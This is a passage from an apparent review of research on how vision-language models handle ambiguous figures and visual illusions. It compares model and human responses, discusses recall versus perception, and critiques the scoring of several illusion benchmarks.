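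The model's descriptions clearly favoured one reading for 38 of the 83 images. For ten others, at least 95% of the descriptions gave neither. For example, the model was asked 40 times what was in a picture of a Necker cube, and each time it described a wireframe drawing of a cube without mentioning the viewpoint. Many people would probably answer that way too, since the question does not ask about the viewpoint.

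In a forced choice, the tester names both readings and asks which one applies. When Agate put such questions about the same ten images, the model chose a reading for every one. Its answers split at least 70 to 30 on seven images and close to evenly on the three Necker cubes. Agate takes this as evidence that the model already had information about the readings but did not report it under the neutral question. That is plausible for the seven uneven splits, but the even ones are harder to interpret because guessing would produce the same result.

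A tester can check for guessing by asking the same question about a control image that shows only one of the readings. A model that uses the picture should answer correctly. Swapping the order of the options shows whether the model tends to pick the first one. It also helps to offer "neither", as Wiseman and Watt did with their participants. With any method, the comparison is fairest when people answer the same question with the same options.

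### The 2024 study of twelve models

Panagopoulou and colleagues ran the first broad test of vision-language models on images with two readings. They collected 29 images, including several versions each of the Rubin vase, the Necker cube, the duck-rabbit and the young-old woman. They applied 121 manipulations to each image, which gave 3,509 pictures. Each manipulation changed the brightness, added one of six colour tints at various strengths, rotated the image by a multiple of 10 degrees, or lowered its resolution by up to half. Twelve models from six families scored labels for every picture, and all except the CLIP models also wrote descriptions.

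Most models clearly preferred one reading, but the two Idefics models and LLaVA-1.5-13b had more moderate preferences. Across all twelve models, the average preference was 64% for the faces in the Rubin vase, 62% for the Necker cube seen from above, 61% for the duck and 51% for the young woman. These averages understate how strongly individual models preferred one reading, because opposite preferences partly cancel out. The preferences for faces and ducks were even stronger in free descriptions. Most descriptions mentioned one reading or none, and few mentioned the young-old woman's age.

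Changing an image's brightness, tint or resolution had little effect on the models' answers, except for the CLIP models and, to a lesser extent, one BLIP-2 model. Rotating the image had a considerably larger effect, and for the Rubin vase and the duck-rabbit, the answers usually changed in a similar pattern across models. Within the LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2 OPT families, rotation changed the answers less in the version with the larger language model.

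The three CLIP models gave exactly the same probabilities for the original images, although two of them were trained on different datasets, one of 400 million image-text pairs and the other of 2 billion. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute this to the models' architecture. But separately trained networks rarely agree exactly, so anyone reusing the results should first rule out an error in the code.

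#### The effect of wording

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of wording. Its abstract states that question wording and synonyms affect the answers more than image manipulations, but its results section calls the effect of synonyms generally mild. The printed averages for the twelve image categories support the abstract on synonyms. Replacing the labels with synonyms changed those averages by about 18 percentage points on average, while varying the question changed them by only about 2. Varying the question had a larger effect on individual models, especially CLIP and the BLIP family.

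The largest change involved a figure that can be seen as a grimacing face or a beggar. The face scored 26% when the labels were "face grimacing" and "begger [sic] sticking out their hands", but 94% when they were "facial contortion" and "panhandler". Panagopoulou and colleagues suggest that "panhandler" scored lower because it is a less familiar word. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Changing "duck" and "rabbit" to "waterfowl" and "bunny" raised the bird's average from 61% to 81%, although "bunny" is surely more familiar than "waterfowl".

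These shifts matter for the paper's main conclusion that the language model plays a major part in how a vision-language model interprets an ambiguous image. The preferences of BLIP-2 FlanT5 and InstructBLIP FlanT5, which have the same language model, correlated at 0.96. Those of BLIP-2 FlanT5 and the smaller BLIP-2 OPT, which share image-text training data but not a language model, correlated at only 0.52. But label scores partly measure how probable the words are regardless of the picture, and two systems with the same language model will share those probabilities, so some of the agreement could come from the scoring method.

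One result in the paper supports this. Most models still showed similar preferences at full tint, when the picture is a single flat colour with nothing left to interpret. One possible correction is to score each label with the real picture and again with a blank one, then subtract the second score from the first. Suppose that in the vase example a blank picture gave −8.0 for "two faces" and −4.4 for "a vase". The differences would be +0.2 and −0.1, and the corrected share for the faces would be 57%. The picture itself would then slightly favour the faces, even though the uncorrected scores favour the vase by 27 to 1.

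#### How many people the study asked

Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that the models do not share people's initial preferences. One of their two human comparisons used only three annotators. Each judged three versions of each of the four classic figures, so the published percentages for those figures (88.89, 11.11, 88.89 and 100) are multiples of one ninth. The percentages for the remaining categories are all multiples of one third. The annotators were all students at an American institution, which the paper acknowledges may have influenced the results.

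Three people are too few to show how a population's answers divide. If 71% of people see the duck first, there is about a one in five chance that at least two of three randomly chosen people will report the rabbit. The table compares the annotators with Wiseman and Watt's larger sample, leaving out people who chose neither reading. The comparison rests on the assumption that the annotators' percentages refer to the same labels as the models'.

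| Reading | Average of 12 models, Panagopoulou and colleagues | Three annotators, Panagopoulou and colleagues | Larger sample, Wiseman and Watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck, not rabbit | 61% | 8 of 9 answers | 71% of 298 people |
| Two faces, not vase | 64% | 8 of 9 answers | 36% of 283 people |
| Young woman, not old | 51% | 9 of 9 answers | 77% of 295 people |
| Cube from above, not below | 62% | 1 of 9 answers | – |

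For the duck-rabbit and the Rubin vase, the annotators' answers are further from the larger sample's than the models' average is. The models also share the preference usually found in people for seeing the Necker cube from above, while the annotators' answers go against it. The annotators' answers are therefore poor evidence that the models differ from people. The table does not prove that the models resemble people either, because the two studies asked different questions and may have used different drawings.

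The second comparison is much stronger. In 2012, Takashima and colleagues showed eight versions of the Rubin vase to 70 people, and Panagopoulou and colleagues later gave the same eight to the models. People favoured the faces in versions 3 and 4, where the two profiles were not uniform, and the vase in versions 6 and 8, where the faces formed a continuous background. The models favoured the faces in versions 1 to 4 but did not favour the vase in 6 or 8, and no individual model reproduced the human pattern.

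This comparison is more convincing because the people and models judged the same images and because it tests whether their answers change in the same way from one version to the next, as well as because of the number of people. A constant preference for the words "two faces" would raise every version's score, so it could not by itself produce or hide such a pattern unless it kept all the scores near the maximum. The finding covers only one figure and old models, but for that figure the difference between models and people is well supported.

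### AmbiBench and the shortage of human answers

AmbiBench, which Ma and colleagues presented in *What do VLMs see?* (2026), is much larger and covers more kinds of ambiguity. Hugging Face's *AmbiBench Metadata* lists nine categories, including two-reading images, camouflage, colour, geometric and motion illusions, and images that contain several scenes. Each entry pairs an image or video with a question and a reference answer. Some questions are open-ended, while others are about a region or require the model to locate something, and their entries can include box coordinates.

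The reference answer for a two-reading image lists both readings, as in "duck; rabbit". Evaluators can use it to check whether a model gives one of these readings or can find both, but not whether the model's preference resembles people's, because the metadata doesn't record how many people reported each reading.

Agate reports that Ma and colleagues also improved a model's score by changing its internal processing. They strengthened certain attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input contribute to each step of processing. Strengthening these heads, which they associate with switching between readings, raised the accuracy of InternVL3-2B, a small vision-language model, from 29% to 42%. The gain suggests that the model had usable information that its normal answers did not reflect, though it still got more than half of the answers wrong.

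Higher accuracy on such a benchmark does not necessarily make a model more like people. If a question requires both readings, a model scores better by naming both the duck and the rabbit, whereas people usually report one at a time. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from images with two readings.

The available human data have the opposite weakness to AmbiBench, in that they cover few images. The BBC postcards provide thousands of answers about one drawing. Wiseman and Watt tested 300 people on four figures, and Takashima and colleagues tested 70 people on eight versions of the Rubin vase, which is one of those four. KiloGram is a dataset of people's descriptions of tangrams, which are figures made from simple geometric pieces. A single tangram can suggest many objects. With several people's descriptions of the same shape, a tester can compare the range of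 names that people and a model produce, including names that a list of two options would have left out. But a tangram need not have two incompatible readings, so it cannot replace the duck-rabbit in a test of which reading a model favours.

Adding human answers to the two-reading part of AmbiBench would be useful even with far fewer than 300 people per image. Thirty answers per image give a standard error of at most about 9 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish an evenly balanced image from one as lopsided as the horse-seal, but not a 60% preference from a 70% one. A tester could collect several hundred answers for the images where smaller differences matter.

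## Separating what a model sees from what it remembers

A model that calls one of the two Müller-Lyer lines longer may be responding to the picture, as people do, or it may have recognised a famous figure and repeated what is usually written about it. The answer "they are the same length" is just as hard to interpret, because textbooks say that too. Agreement with human perception or with the measured lengths therefore doesn't show how a model arrived at its answer.

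### Networks that had never read about illusions

Before vision-language models were common, researchers tested networks trained only on images or video. If such a network responded to an illusion as people do, the response could not have come from a description of the illusion in its training data.

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frames of a video, on about five hours of film from cameras that visitors to a Disney resort wore on their caps. They then gave it 20 identical copies of the rotating snakes, a still picture of patterned rings that seem to turn, and measured the movement between the frames it predicted next. The correct prediction was no movement. After about 400,000 frames of training, the network predicted that the rings would rotate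 in the direction people report. It predicted almost no movement for a control image, which had the same shapes and colours in an order that looks still to people. For a picture of four rings, the average shift was 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 for the control.

People do not see a ring rotate while they attend to it directly, but the network predicted rotation in all four rings at once. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) followed up with 1,500 images in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* and found that such networks separated motion illusions from ordinary photographs and paintings.

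In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) studied brightness and colour by training three small networks to clean up photographs. One removed noise, one removed blur and one corrected for the colour of the light. Each network outputs an image, so the team could input two identical grey patches with different surroundings and check whether they came out different. The noise-removing network shifted the patches in the direction people perceive for four of five greyscale illusions. The deblurring network also matched people on four and the colour-correcting network on three, but both shifted the patches the opposite way for one illusion.

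Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared networks of different depths. Three networks with two hidden layers shifted in the same direction as human perception in 14 of 15 greyscale cases, and three with four hidden layers did so in 12 of 15. A 17-layer network built for real image processing matched the human direction for only two of five illusions, and its shifts were very small. So these illusions do not appear in every network that learns to clean up photographs, and a match in direction is weak evidence that a network works as human vision does.

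Sun and Dekel (2021) tested two image classifiers on the scintillating grid in *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*. In this illusion, white disks lie where grey bars cross on a black background, and people see black smudges flicker inside the disks. Sun and Dekel darkened the disks from white to black in 20 steps and measured how far each classifier's internal activity was from its activity for the white disks. Without an illusion, this distance should keep growing as the disks get darker. In one of the classifiers, VGG-19, it peaked when the disks were mid-grey and then fell, so the network's activity for white disks was closer to its activity for black disks than for mid-grey ones.

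The effect was much weaker when the bars were wavy, although their shade had not changed. This counts against a more mundane explanation, that mid-grey disks partly disappear because they are almost the same shade as the bars. Wavy bars also weaken the illusion for people. The direct comparison with human vision was limited, since the two observers who rated the illusion were the paper's own authors. Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024), in *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye’s Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, collected human responses for a different illusion. They trained networks to tell horizontal bars from tilted ones and found that the networks made human-like errors on horizontal bars that look tilted.

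Recall of descriptions cannot explain these results. PredNet and the photograph-cleaning networks were trained without text, and the only text used to train Sun and Dekel's classifiers was the names of 1,000 kinds of object, which don't describe how a grid of disks looks to people. The experiments show that learning from ordinary images can be enough to produce illusion-like responses, but not that vision-language models produce them this way, since those models have also learned from text about illusions.

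### Models that report illusions where there are none

A tester can check whether a model is recalling an answer by altering a famous figure so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Ullman (2024) did this for ten illusions in *The Illusion-Illusion*. One picture had the arrows of the Müller-Lyer figure, but one shaft was plainly longer than the other. Another resembled the duck-rabbit but showed an ordinary duck, with the question "Is this the head of a rabbit, or the head of a duck?" Ullman calls such pictures illusion-illusions because only a model would mistake them for illusions. He asked eight vision-language models about the real illusions, these look-alikes and simpler control images.

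GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the real illusions as illusions, but they also reported illusions in most of the look-alikes. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they reported illusions in all or nearly all of the look-alikes. This second result is weaker evidence of recall, because the prompt falsely calls the look-alike an illusion and a model might accept that. The other five models showed no clear pattern and did badly overall.

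The three leading models also described some of the control images as illusions. Ullman used those images to check that the models could make the basic comparison, for example between the brightness of two blocks, so he lacks that confirmation for some figures. There were no human participants, and Ullman scored the free-form answers himself. The study shows convincingly that the error exists, as he intended, but not how common it is.

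Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) addressed several of these weaknesses in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. They drew genuine illusions, look-alikes, and versions of both without the inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion. In their look-alike of the Ebbinghaus figure, the circle that normally only looks larger really is larger. For each image, they asked one question about how the figure really is and another about how it appears, with fixed answer options.

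They also tested a subset of the images on 52 people. Their Ponzo figure, in which converging lines should make two equal lines look unequal, misled only 28.9% of the participants, so they removed it. That left 112 images of 14 illusions. The table gives the percentage of images for which the models got both answers right without a worked example.

| Image | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
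| Genuine illusion | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Look-alike with a real difference | 14.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| The same look-alike without inducers | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100.0% |

For each model, the two lower rows include only look-alikes whose genuine counterpart the model had answered correctly, 21 images for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5. The models could evidently answer correctly on genuine illusions without comparing the shapes. GPT-4o even did better than people on the genuine illusions, mostly because people often cannot tell what an illusion figure is really like. On the look-alikes, both models usually got the appearance right and then claimed there was no real difference.

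GPT-4o made this mistake much more often when the inducers were present, as one would expect if recognising the figure triggered a remembered answer. Claude 3.5 made it almost as often without them. In 15 of its 17 cases without inducers, it answered the question about appearance correctly, so it had probably detected the difference that it then denied when asked about the facts. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the cause is a general tendency to answer "same" or trouble with unusual abstract images. Their prompt may also have contributed, because its request for the actual features "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you" hints that appearance and reality differ.

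Zhao and colleagues cite these two studies as confirming that models' errors on illusions come mainly from prior knowledge, not perception. The evidence supports this for GPT-4o on look-alikes, but the cause of Claude 3.5's errors remains unclear.

#### Larger tests with reversed answers

The same tendency shows up in the total score when a test has equal numbers of original and altered figures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on six classic illusions and on versions altered so that the correct answer reversed. The models scored at about chance. A model that always gave the well-known answer would get the same score, because that answer is right for every original and wrong for every altered version.

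In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions, versions altered at ten strengths, and matched images without inducers (the elements that cause the illusion). GPT-5 answered 91.72% of the original illusions correctly but only 4.45% of the altered ones. Without inducers, it answered 96.55% of the originals and 52.24% of the altered images correctly. It therefore missed many real differences even in plain pictures, but it missed far more when the picture resembled an illusion.

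Sun and colleagues divide one drop by the other to get what they call an illusion multiplier:

$$R=\frac{91.72-4.45}{96.55-52.24}=\frac{87.27}{44.31}\approx 1.97$$

They interpret values well above 1 as memory overriding vision, values near 1 as competition between the two, and values below 1 as weak vision. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.01 and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.13. The ratio can't fully support these interpretations. GPT-5-Nano scored 0.12 because its accuracy hardly changed on the illusions (46% and 47%) and rose from 56% to 66% on the controls. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations became stronger, even though larger differences should be easier to see. Something besides vision and memory of illusions must have affected those answers.

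The team also told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures by 64 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can see the alteration once it stops relying on memory. But both changes would also occur if the model merely switched from answering "same" to answering "different", without looking more closely.

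### Watanabe's study of two current models

Most of these models have since been replaced. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, in October 2026. Eiji Watanabe, who had also led the PredNet study, wrote a program that drew 300 new images of 25 illusions. The illusions involve length, shape, lightness, colour, illusory contours, depth and apparent motion. He left out ambiguous figures such as the duck-rabbit.

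Each illusion appears in three forms. The normal form is the illusion itself. The reversed form switches the inducers around, so in the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the other line should look longer. The control form has no inducers. Watanabe drew each form four times with different colours, sizes and positions. For 11 of the illusions, two of the four control drawings contain a real difference of 10%, for example between the lengths of two lines.

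Every image came with eight levels of instruction, which Watanabe calls rungs, numbered from −1 to 6. The rungs for the Müller-Lyer figure are as follows.

| Rung | What the model is told or asked |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact, that the line which should look shorter is slightly longer; then which line looks longer |
| 0 | Only "Which line looks longer?" |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances |
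| 2 | "Which line is actually longer?" |
| 3 | That the figure is an illusion |
| 4 | That it is an illusion of length |
| 5 | The name of the illusion |
| 6 | The truth, that the lines are equally long; then which line looks longer |

On all rungs except 2, the question is how the picture looks. Each rung had three wordings, and Watanabe asked each wording 16 times, which gives 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers. He collected that many from both models, once with thinking switched off and once with it allowed, for a total of 460,800. When allowed to think, which here means writing out reasoning before answering, Haiku did so in 99% of calls and Sonnet in 31%.

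#### The two measures

The simplest measure is the share of answers that name the illusion, but it can mislead. A model may be biased toward the word "top". It may also rarely answer "same" after a prompt such as "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?", because the wording seems to call for a choice. Watanabe therefore uses one measure for the 13 figures where the model chooses between two sides and another for the 12 where it answers a yes-or-no question.

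For the two-sided figures he counts only the answers that name a side, and calculates the share of them that name the illusion side:

$$D=\frac{n_{\text{ill}}}{n_{\text{ill}}+n_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose a model is shown 100 normal images, where the fins should make the top line look longer, and 100 reversed images, where they should make the bottom line look longer. If it always answers "top", it matches the illusion only on the 100 normal images, so $D$ is 100/200 = 0.5. If it matches the illusion on 90 of the normal images and 80 of the reversed ones, $D$ is 170/200 = 0.85.

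Because $D$ excludes "same" answers, it can be high for a model that rarely reports the illusion. A model that answers "same" 190 times and names the illusion side in nine of the other ten answers has a $D$ of 0.9. Watanabe counts an effect only if at least 10% of the answers name a side.

The yes-or-no figures need a different measure because their reversed form has the same expected answer as the normal one. A ring pattern that seems to turn clockwise or anticlockwise still gets "yes, it moves". Here Watanabe subtracts the rate of the illusion answer on the control images from its rate on the illusion images:

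$$\Delta=p_{\text{ill}}(\text{normal, reversed})-p(\text{illusion answer}\mid\text{control})$$

If a model's answer is "yes, it moves" for 98% of the illusion images and 98% of the controls, $\Delta$ is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0. For the Hering figure, in which radiating lines make two straight lines look bowed, Sonnet with thinking had a $\Delta$ of 0.93 at rung 0, because its answers almost always described the effect for the illusion images and never for the controls.

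When a model gives the illusion answer to 98% of controls, $\Delta$ cannot exceed 0.02, so a value of 0 means the test could not have detected an illusion. A high $\Delta$ does not rule out recall. Without its radiating lines, the Hering figure is just two parallel lines, so a model may answer differently because it no longer recognises the illusion.

#### What the models answered

The main results depend heavily on whether the question was about fact or appearance.

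| Result | Haiku, no thinking | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet, no thinking | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the fact (rung 2) | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Correct side for a real 10% difference in controls (rung 0) | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Illusion answers about appearance after the truth (rung 6) | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Average $D$ after the truth (rung 6) | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
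| Figures with an effect that followed the picture (rung 6) | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

Illusion answers almost disappeared when the question was about the fact, especially for Sonnet. They returned when the question was about appearance, even when the prompt had given the illusion's name or the true answer. Among the appearance questions, only the warning not to be fooled reduced them. For Sonnet with thinking, $D$ was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96), clearly above the 0.5 expected from a fixed preference. For Haiku without thinking, $D$ stayed close to 0.5, so most of its illusion answers did not follow the inducers.

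Sonnet with thinking averaged 0.85, but its scores varied sharply between figures. It scored 0.98 or more on eight of the 13 two-sided figures, including the Müller-Lyer, the Ebbinghaus and the checker shadow. On the Ponzo, the Jastrow and the vertical-horizontal figure it scored about 0.5, which means its answers had no consistent direction. The scores near 0.5 might reflect a real difference from human vision, but Watanabe did not test his drawings on people, and the Ponzo figure of Shinozaki and colleagues shows that a drawing can fail to produce the intended illusion.

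When the prompt stated the false fact (rung −1), the models still mostly named the illusion side on illusion images, with $D$ between 0.81 and 0.87. On control images, Sonnet usually repeated the side named in the prompt, so the inducers in the illusion images seem to have outweighed a statement it otherwise tended to accept. With thinking off, Haiku more often named the opposite side even on controls, perhaps because it took "even so" as a hint, so its answers at this rung are hard to interpret.

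The models also gave the illusion answer for the control images of five figures. In every setting, they said that the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern seemed to move, and that the Fraser figure was a spiral, in 94 to 100% of calls about images without the effect. They reported a triangle in at least 90% of Kanizsa controls, whose shapes face outwards and outline nothing. Sonnet reported a triangle more often in these controls than in the real Kanizsa figure. In summaries of their reasoning from a preliminary check, the models named the illusion and its typical answer before responding, which is strong evidence of recall for these figures.

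The rotating snakes, the remaining case, show why one measure isn't enough. The models described the control picture as rotating in 92 to 100% of calls, which looks like pure recall. But Watanabe also asked about the direction of rotation. At rung 0, Sonnet with thinking named the predicted direction almost every time, with a $D$ of 0.99, while Haiku chose one direction regardless of the picture and scored 0.50 to 0.53. Sonnet apparently used the order of light and dark in the rings to choose a direction, even though it would have reported rotation anyway.

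#### What the study cannot decide

New drawings rule out matching to a stored picture, and $D$ cancels a preference for one side, but a model could still be applying a learned rule. Suppose it has learned from text that the Müller-Lyer line with outward fins looks longer. It can find the outward fins in a new drawing and change its answer when they change sides. It can also keep to that answer after being told that the lines are equal, because the rule is about how long they look. Its $D$ would be 1.0 even if it represented length without distortion.

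Watanabe acknowledges this. His data cannot separate an effect that resembles human perception from knowledge of how people describe such figures.

The near-zero rate of illusion answers at rung 2 is ambiguous for a similar reason. The compared lines or shades in the illusion images are always equal, so a model that recognises the figure and recalls "they are really the same" is right every time. The 10% differences show only that the models can make the comparison in pictures without inducers. The study has no images that look like an illusion but contain a real difference, the combination GPT-4o failed on in 2025.

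The study also covers only two models from one developer, each limited to one-word answers. Watanabe has released the drawing program and all the responses, so others can add models, human viewers and the missing type of image.

### The controls a test needs

A test needs four controls: new drawings, reversed inducers, removed inducers and a real difference to detect, which should appear both with and without the inducers. The next table shows why, using five hypothetical models that are all asked "Which line is longer?" about newly drawn Müller-Lyer figures. In the last column, the fins favour the top line, but the bottom line is so much longer that people still see it as longer.

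| How the model answers | Equal lines, fins favour top | Equal lines, fins favour bottom | Equal lines, no fins | Bottom longer, no fins | Bottom much longer, fins favour top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "top" | Top | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| Compares the lengths correctly | Same | Same | Same | Bottom | Bottom |
| Recalls that the lines are equal | Same | Same | Same | Bottom | Same |
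| Applies the rule about fins | Top | Bottom | Same | Bottom | Top |
| Has an illusion like people's | Top | Bottom | Same | Bottom | Bottom |

Without the last column, we could not distinguish a model that compares the lengths from one that recalls the standard explanation, or a model that applies a rule from one that has the illusion. A real model may also mix these strategies, or follow the rule only until the lines differ obviously, so it is better to change the length in small steps, as the MindSet: Vision toolbox allows, and find where the model's answer switches. In people, the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with the angle and length of the fins. If a model's switching point shifted in the same way, a verbal rule would be a much less likely explanation, since "outward fins look longer" does not specify by how much. This comparison requires human answers to the same drawings.

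The tester should check the control without inducers for two faults. If models answer "yes, it moves" for nearly every control, the figure cannot reveal an illusion, and the tester should report it separately. If removing the inducers makes the figure unrecognisable, a better control keeps the figure's general look and changes only the critical feature, for example by reordering the colours in the rotating snakes.

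Images with two readings need adapted controls, since they have no true length to measure. For the duck-rabbit, a picture of only a duck or only a rabbit replaces the control image that has a real difference. A model that calls Ullman's ordinary duck an ambiguous figure is recalling the duck-rabbit. The reversal control would use two versions of the duck-rabbit, one with a stronger duck and one with a stronger rabbit. Viewers would confirm that both animals remain visible in each, and the test would then be whether the model's preference follows the change.

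## What scores on illusion benchmarks show

Measurable illusions and misread photographs have correct answers, so a benchmark can report the percentage a model gets right. To interpret that percentage, readers also need to know what guessing would score and what people score on the same questions. Guessing scores about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 65% is only about 30% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

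The total can also hide a preference for one answer. In February 2026 the DataCV Workshop (2026) ran a competition in which teams tried to make vision-language models more reliable on illusions without training them. The first task used original and altered illusions from Sun and colleagues. For an original, the correct answer to a question such as "Are the two lines the same length?" is yes, and for an altered version it is no. If $H$ is the share of originals that get a "yes" and $F$ is the share of altered images that get one, the score is

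$$A=\frac{H+(1-F)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{H-F}{2}$$

In the ranking in *Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one team scored 59.05% and another 60.00%. The first team's system answered "yes" for 83% of the originals and 65% of the altered images, while the second team's answered "yes" for 59% and 39%, respectively. The two systems were about equally poor at telling originals from altered images, but the first was much more inclined to answer "yes".

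### VIA-Bench

Hou and colleagues gave the 1,004 multiple-choice questions of VIA-Bench to more than 20 models, all available by 18 November 2025. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.23%, compared with 93.30% for humans. OpenAI's o3 came second with 60.20%.

Gemini 3 Pro's 69.23% is an average of twelve numbers, because Hou and colleagues scored each of six categories in two ways. One method searches the model's reply for the chosen letter, and the other uses a second language model to match the reply to an option. Gemini 3 Pro averages 64.75% by the first method and 73.70% by the second. Both methods scored the same replies, so the nine-point difference comes from the scoring method rather than the model's vision. One of the search patterns accepts any isolated letter from A to D, so it could count the word "A" as an answer.

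The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column shows how GPT-4 Turbo did when it received the questions without the images.

| Category | People | Gemini 3 Pro, letter search | Gemini 3 Pro, model as judge | GPT-4 Turbo, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies, such as extra fingers | 87.45 | 43.51 | 44.49 | 2.85 |
| Colour | 85.57 | 53.33 | 56.82 | 25.87 |
| Motion | 100.00 | 69.87 | 99.36 | 87.95 |
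| Finding the odd one out | 96.58 | 79.32 | 83.76 | 35.04 |
| Geometry and space | 98.75 | 81.23 | 89.88 | 61.11 |
| Other illusions | 91.47 | 61.24 | 67.91 | 24.81 |

The motion questions hardly test vision. A typical one asks whether the image is moving or pulsing, and a model can correctly answer "no" without using the image, because a still image cannot move. The larger of two InternVL3.5 models scored 4.49% on these questions, and the smaller one scored 82.69%. The larger model may have interpreted the questions as asking how the image looks, and many people would also answer "yes" to that.

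Random guessing would score 28.45% on the anomalies. GPT-5's chat version, which was given the images, scored 0.25% by one method and 2.26% by the other, similar to GPT-4 Turbo without any image. A model that merely had poor vision would score near the guessing rate, so a score this low means that the model reliably chose a particular wrong option. Hou and colleagues wrote the wrong options to reflect common expectations, and the model presumably answered "five" for hands with six fingers.

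Much of the gap between models' and people's scores comes from these anomalies, which are not illusions. Excluding them and using only the second scoring method shrinks Gemini 3 Pro's gap to about 15 points.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether telling a model to reason step by step helps. They conclude that such prompts often lower accuracy, but the averages barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 55.01% to 54.86% with a simple prompt and to 54.32% with a detailed one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained about one point with the simple prompt and lost about a point with the detailed one. Its accuracy on motion questions rose by almost 15 points with the simple prompt, and the team traced the gain to the model's use of the argument that images are static.

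### IllusionReasoning

IllusionReasoning, the set of 650 misread photographs and over 3,000 questions from Zhao and colleagues, covers models available around May 2026. With thinking switched off, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.39%, GPT-5.5 59.22% and the largest Qwen3.5 model 57.28%. Model size was a poor guide to accuracy, as a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.47% while an InternVL3.5 model with 241 billion scored 47.49%.

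Zhao and colleagues give no human score, and the 93.30% from VIA-Bench can't be used instead because its images and questions are different. People answering on first impression would score badly, because the team kept only pictures that had misled its annotators. They might do very well after a longer look, but nobody has reported a score for that. The best model, at 61.39%, therefore made many errors, but we can't conclude that it did worse than people.

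GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human judges on 99% of 200 sampled cases. But for questions about the cause of an illusion, it was instructed to accept an answer with several explanations if any one of them was correct, so a model could raise its score by listing many.

The team also asked models to describe the photographs, and sorted the descriptions by whether they matched the human mistake, the real scene or neither. Depending on the model, roughly 30 to 60% matched neither. Most of these left out the part of the picture that causes the illusion and made safe statements about less important things. Zhao and colleagues warn that training may encourage this if it penalises only false statements. Their concern is reasonable, but not all of these descriptions are failures. The example they give mentions both possibilities, which may be the best answer when the photograph is ambiguous.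 The team also asked only for a general description, without mentioning the illusion.

Thinking had mixed effects. The next table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with thinking switched on. The first column of numbers covers yes-or-no questions about what is present. The last two columns concern the cause of the illusion, which the model either explained in its own words or chose from a list.

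| Model | Detection | Description | Cause, own words | Cause, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.6 | +1.5 | +3.4 | +7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +3.7 | +2.7 | +4.2 | +2.7 |
| Seed-2.0 | +4.3 | +2.7 | +9.4 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.6V, 106B | +4.9 | +3.8 | +4.2 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | −3.3 | +2.6 | +4.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.6, 35B | −3.6 | +2.3 | +9.1 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B | −1.2 | +1.9 | +8.3 | −5.2 |

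Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that models choose better from a list without thinking holds for the four open models but not for Gemini, GPT-5.5 or Seed-2.0. Thinking improved descriptions and free explanations in all seven models. Even with thinking, Gemini answered only 67.83% of the detection questions correctly.

The best evidence on models released since the summer of 2026 is Watanabe's October test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, though it has no overall accuracy score to compare with these benchmarks. When Sonnet was allowed to think, its answers to the neutral question about appearance followed the illusion slightly more often in calls where it did think ($D$ = 0.93) than in calls where it didn't ($D$ = 0.88). But Sonnet chose when to think, so the two groups of calls may have involved different figures.

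### How far a score moves without retraining

The same model can score very differently depending on how a program prepares its inputs and combines its answers. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the first DataCV task that used Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 90.48% on the official test of 630 images. The program sorts each question into one of seven types by keyword, alters most images to weaken the illusion, and adds a prompt written for that type. It then asks the model five times and takes the majority answer.

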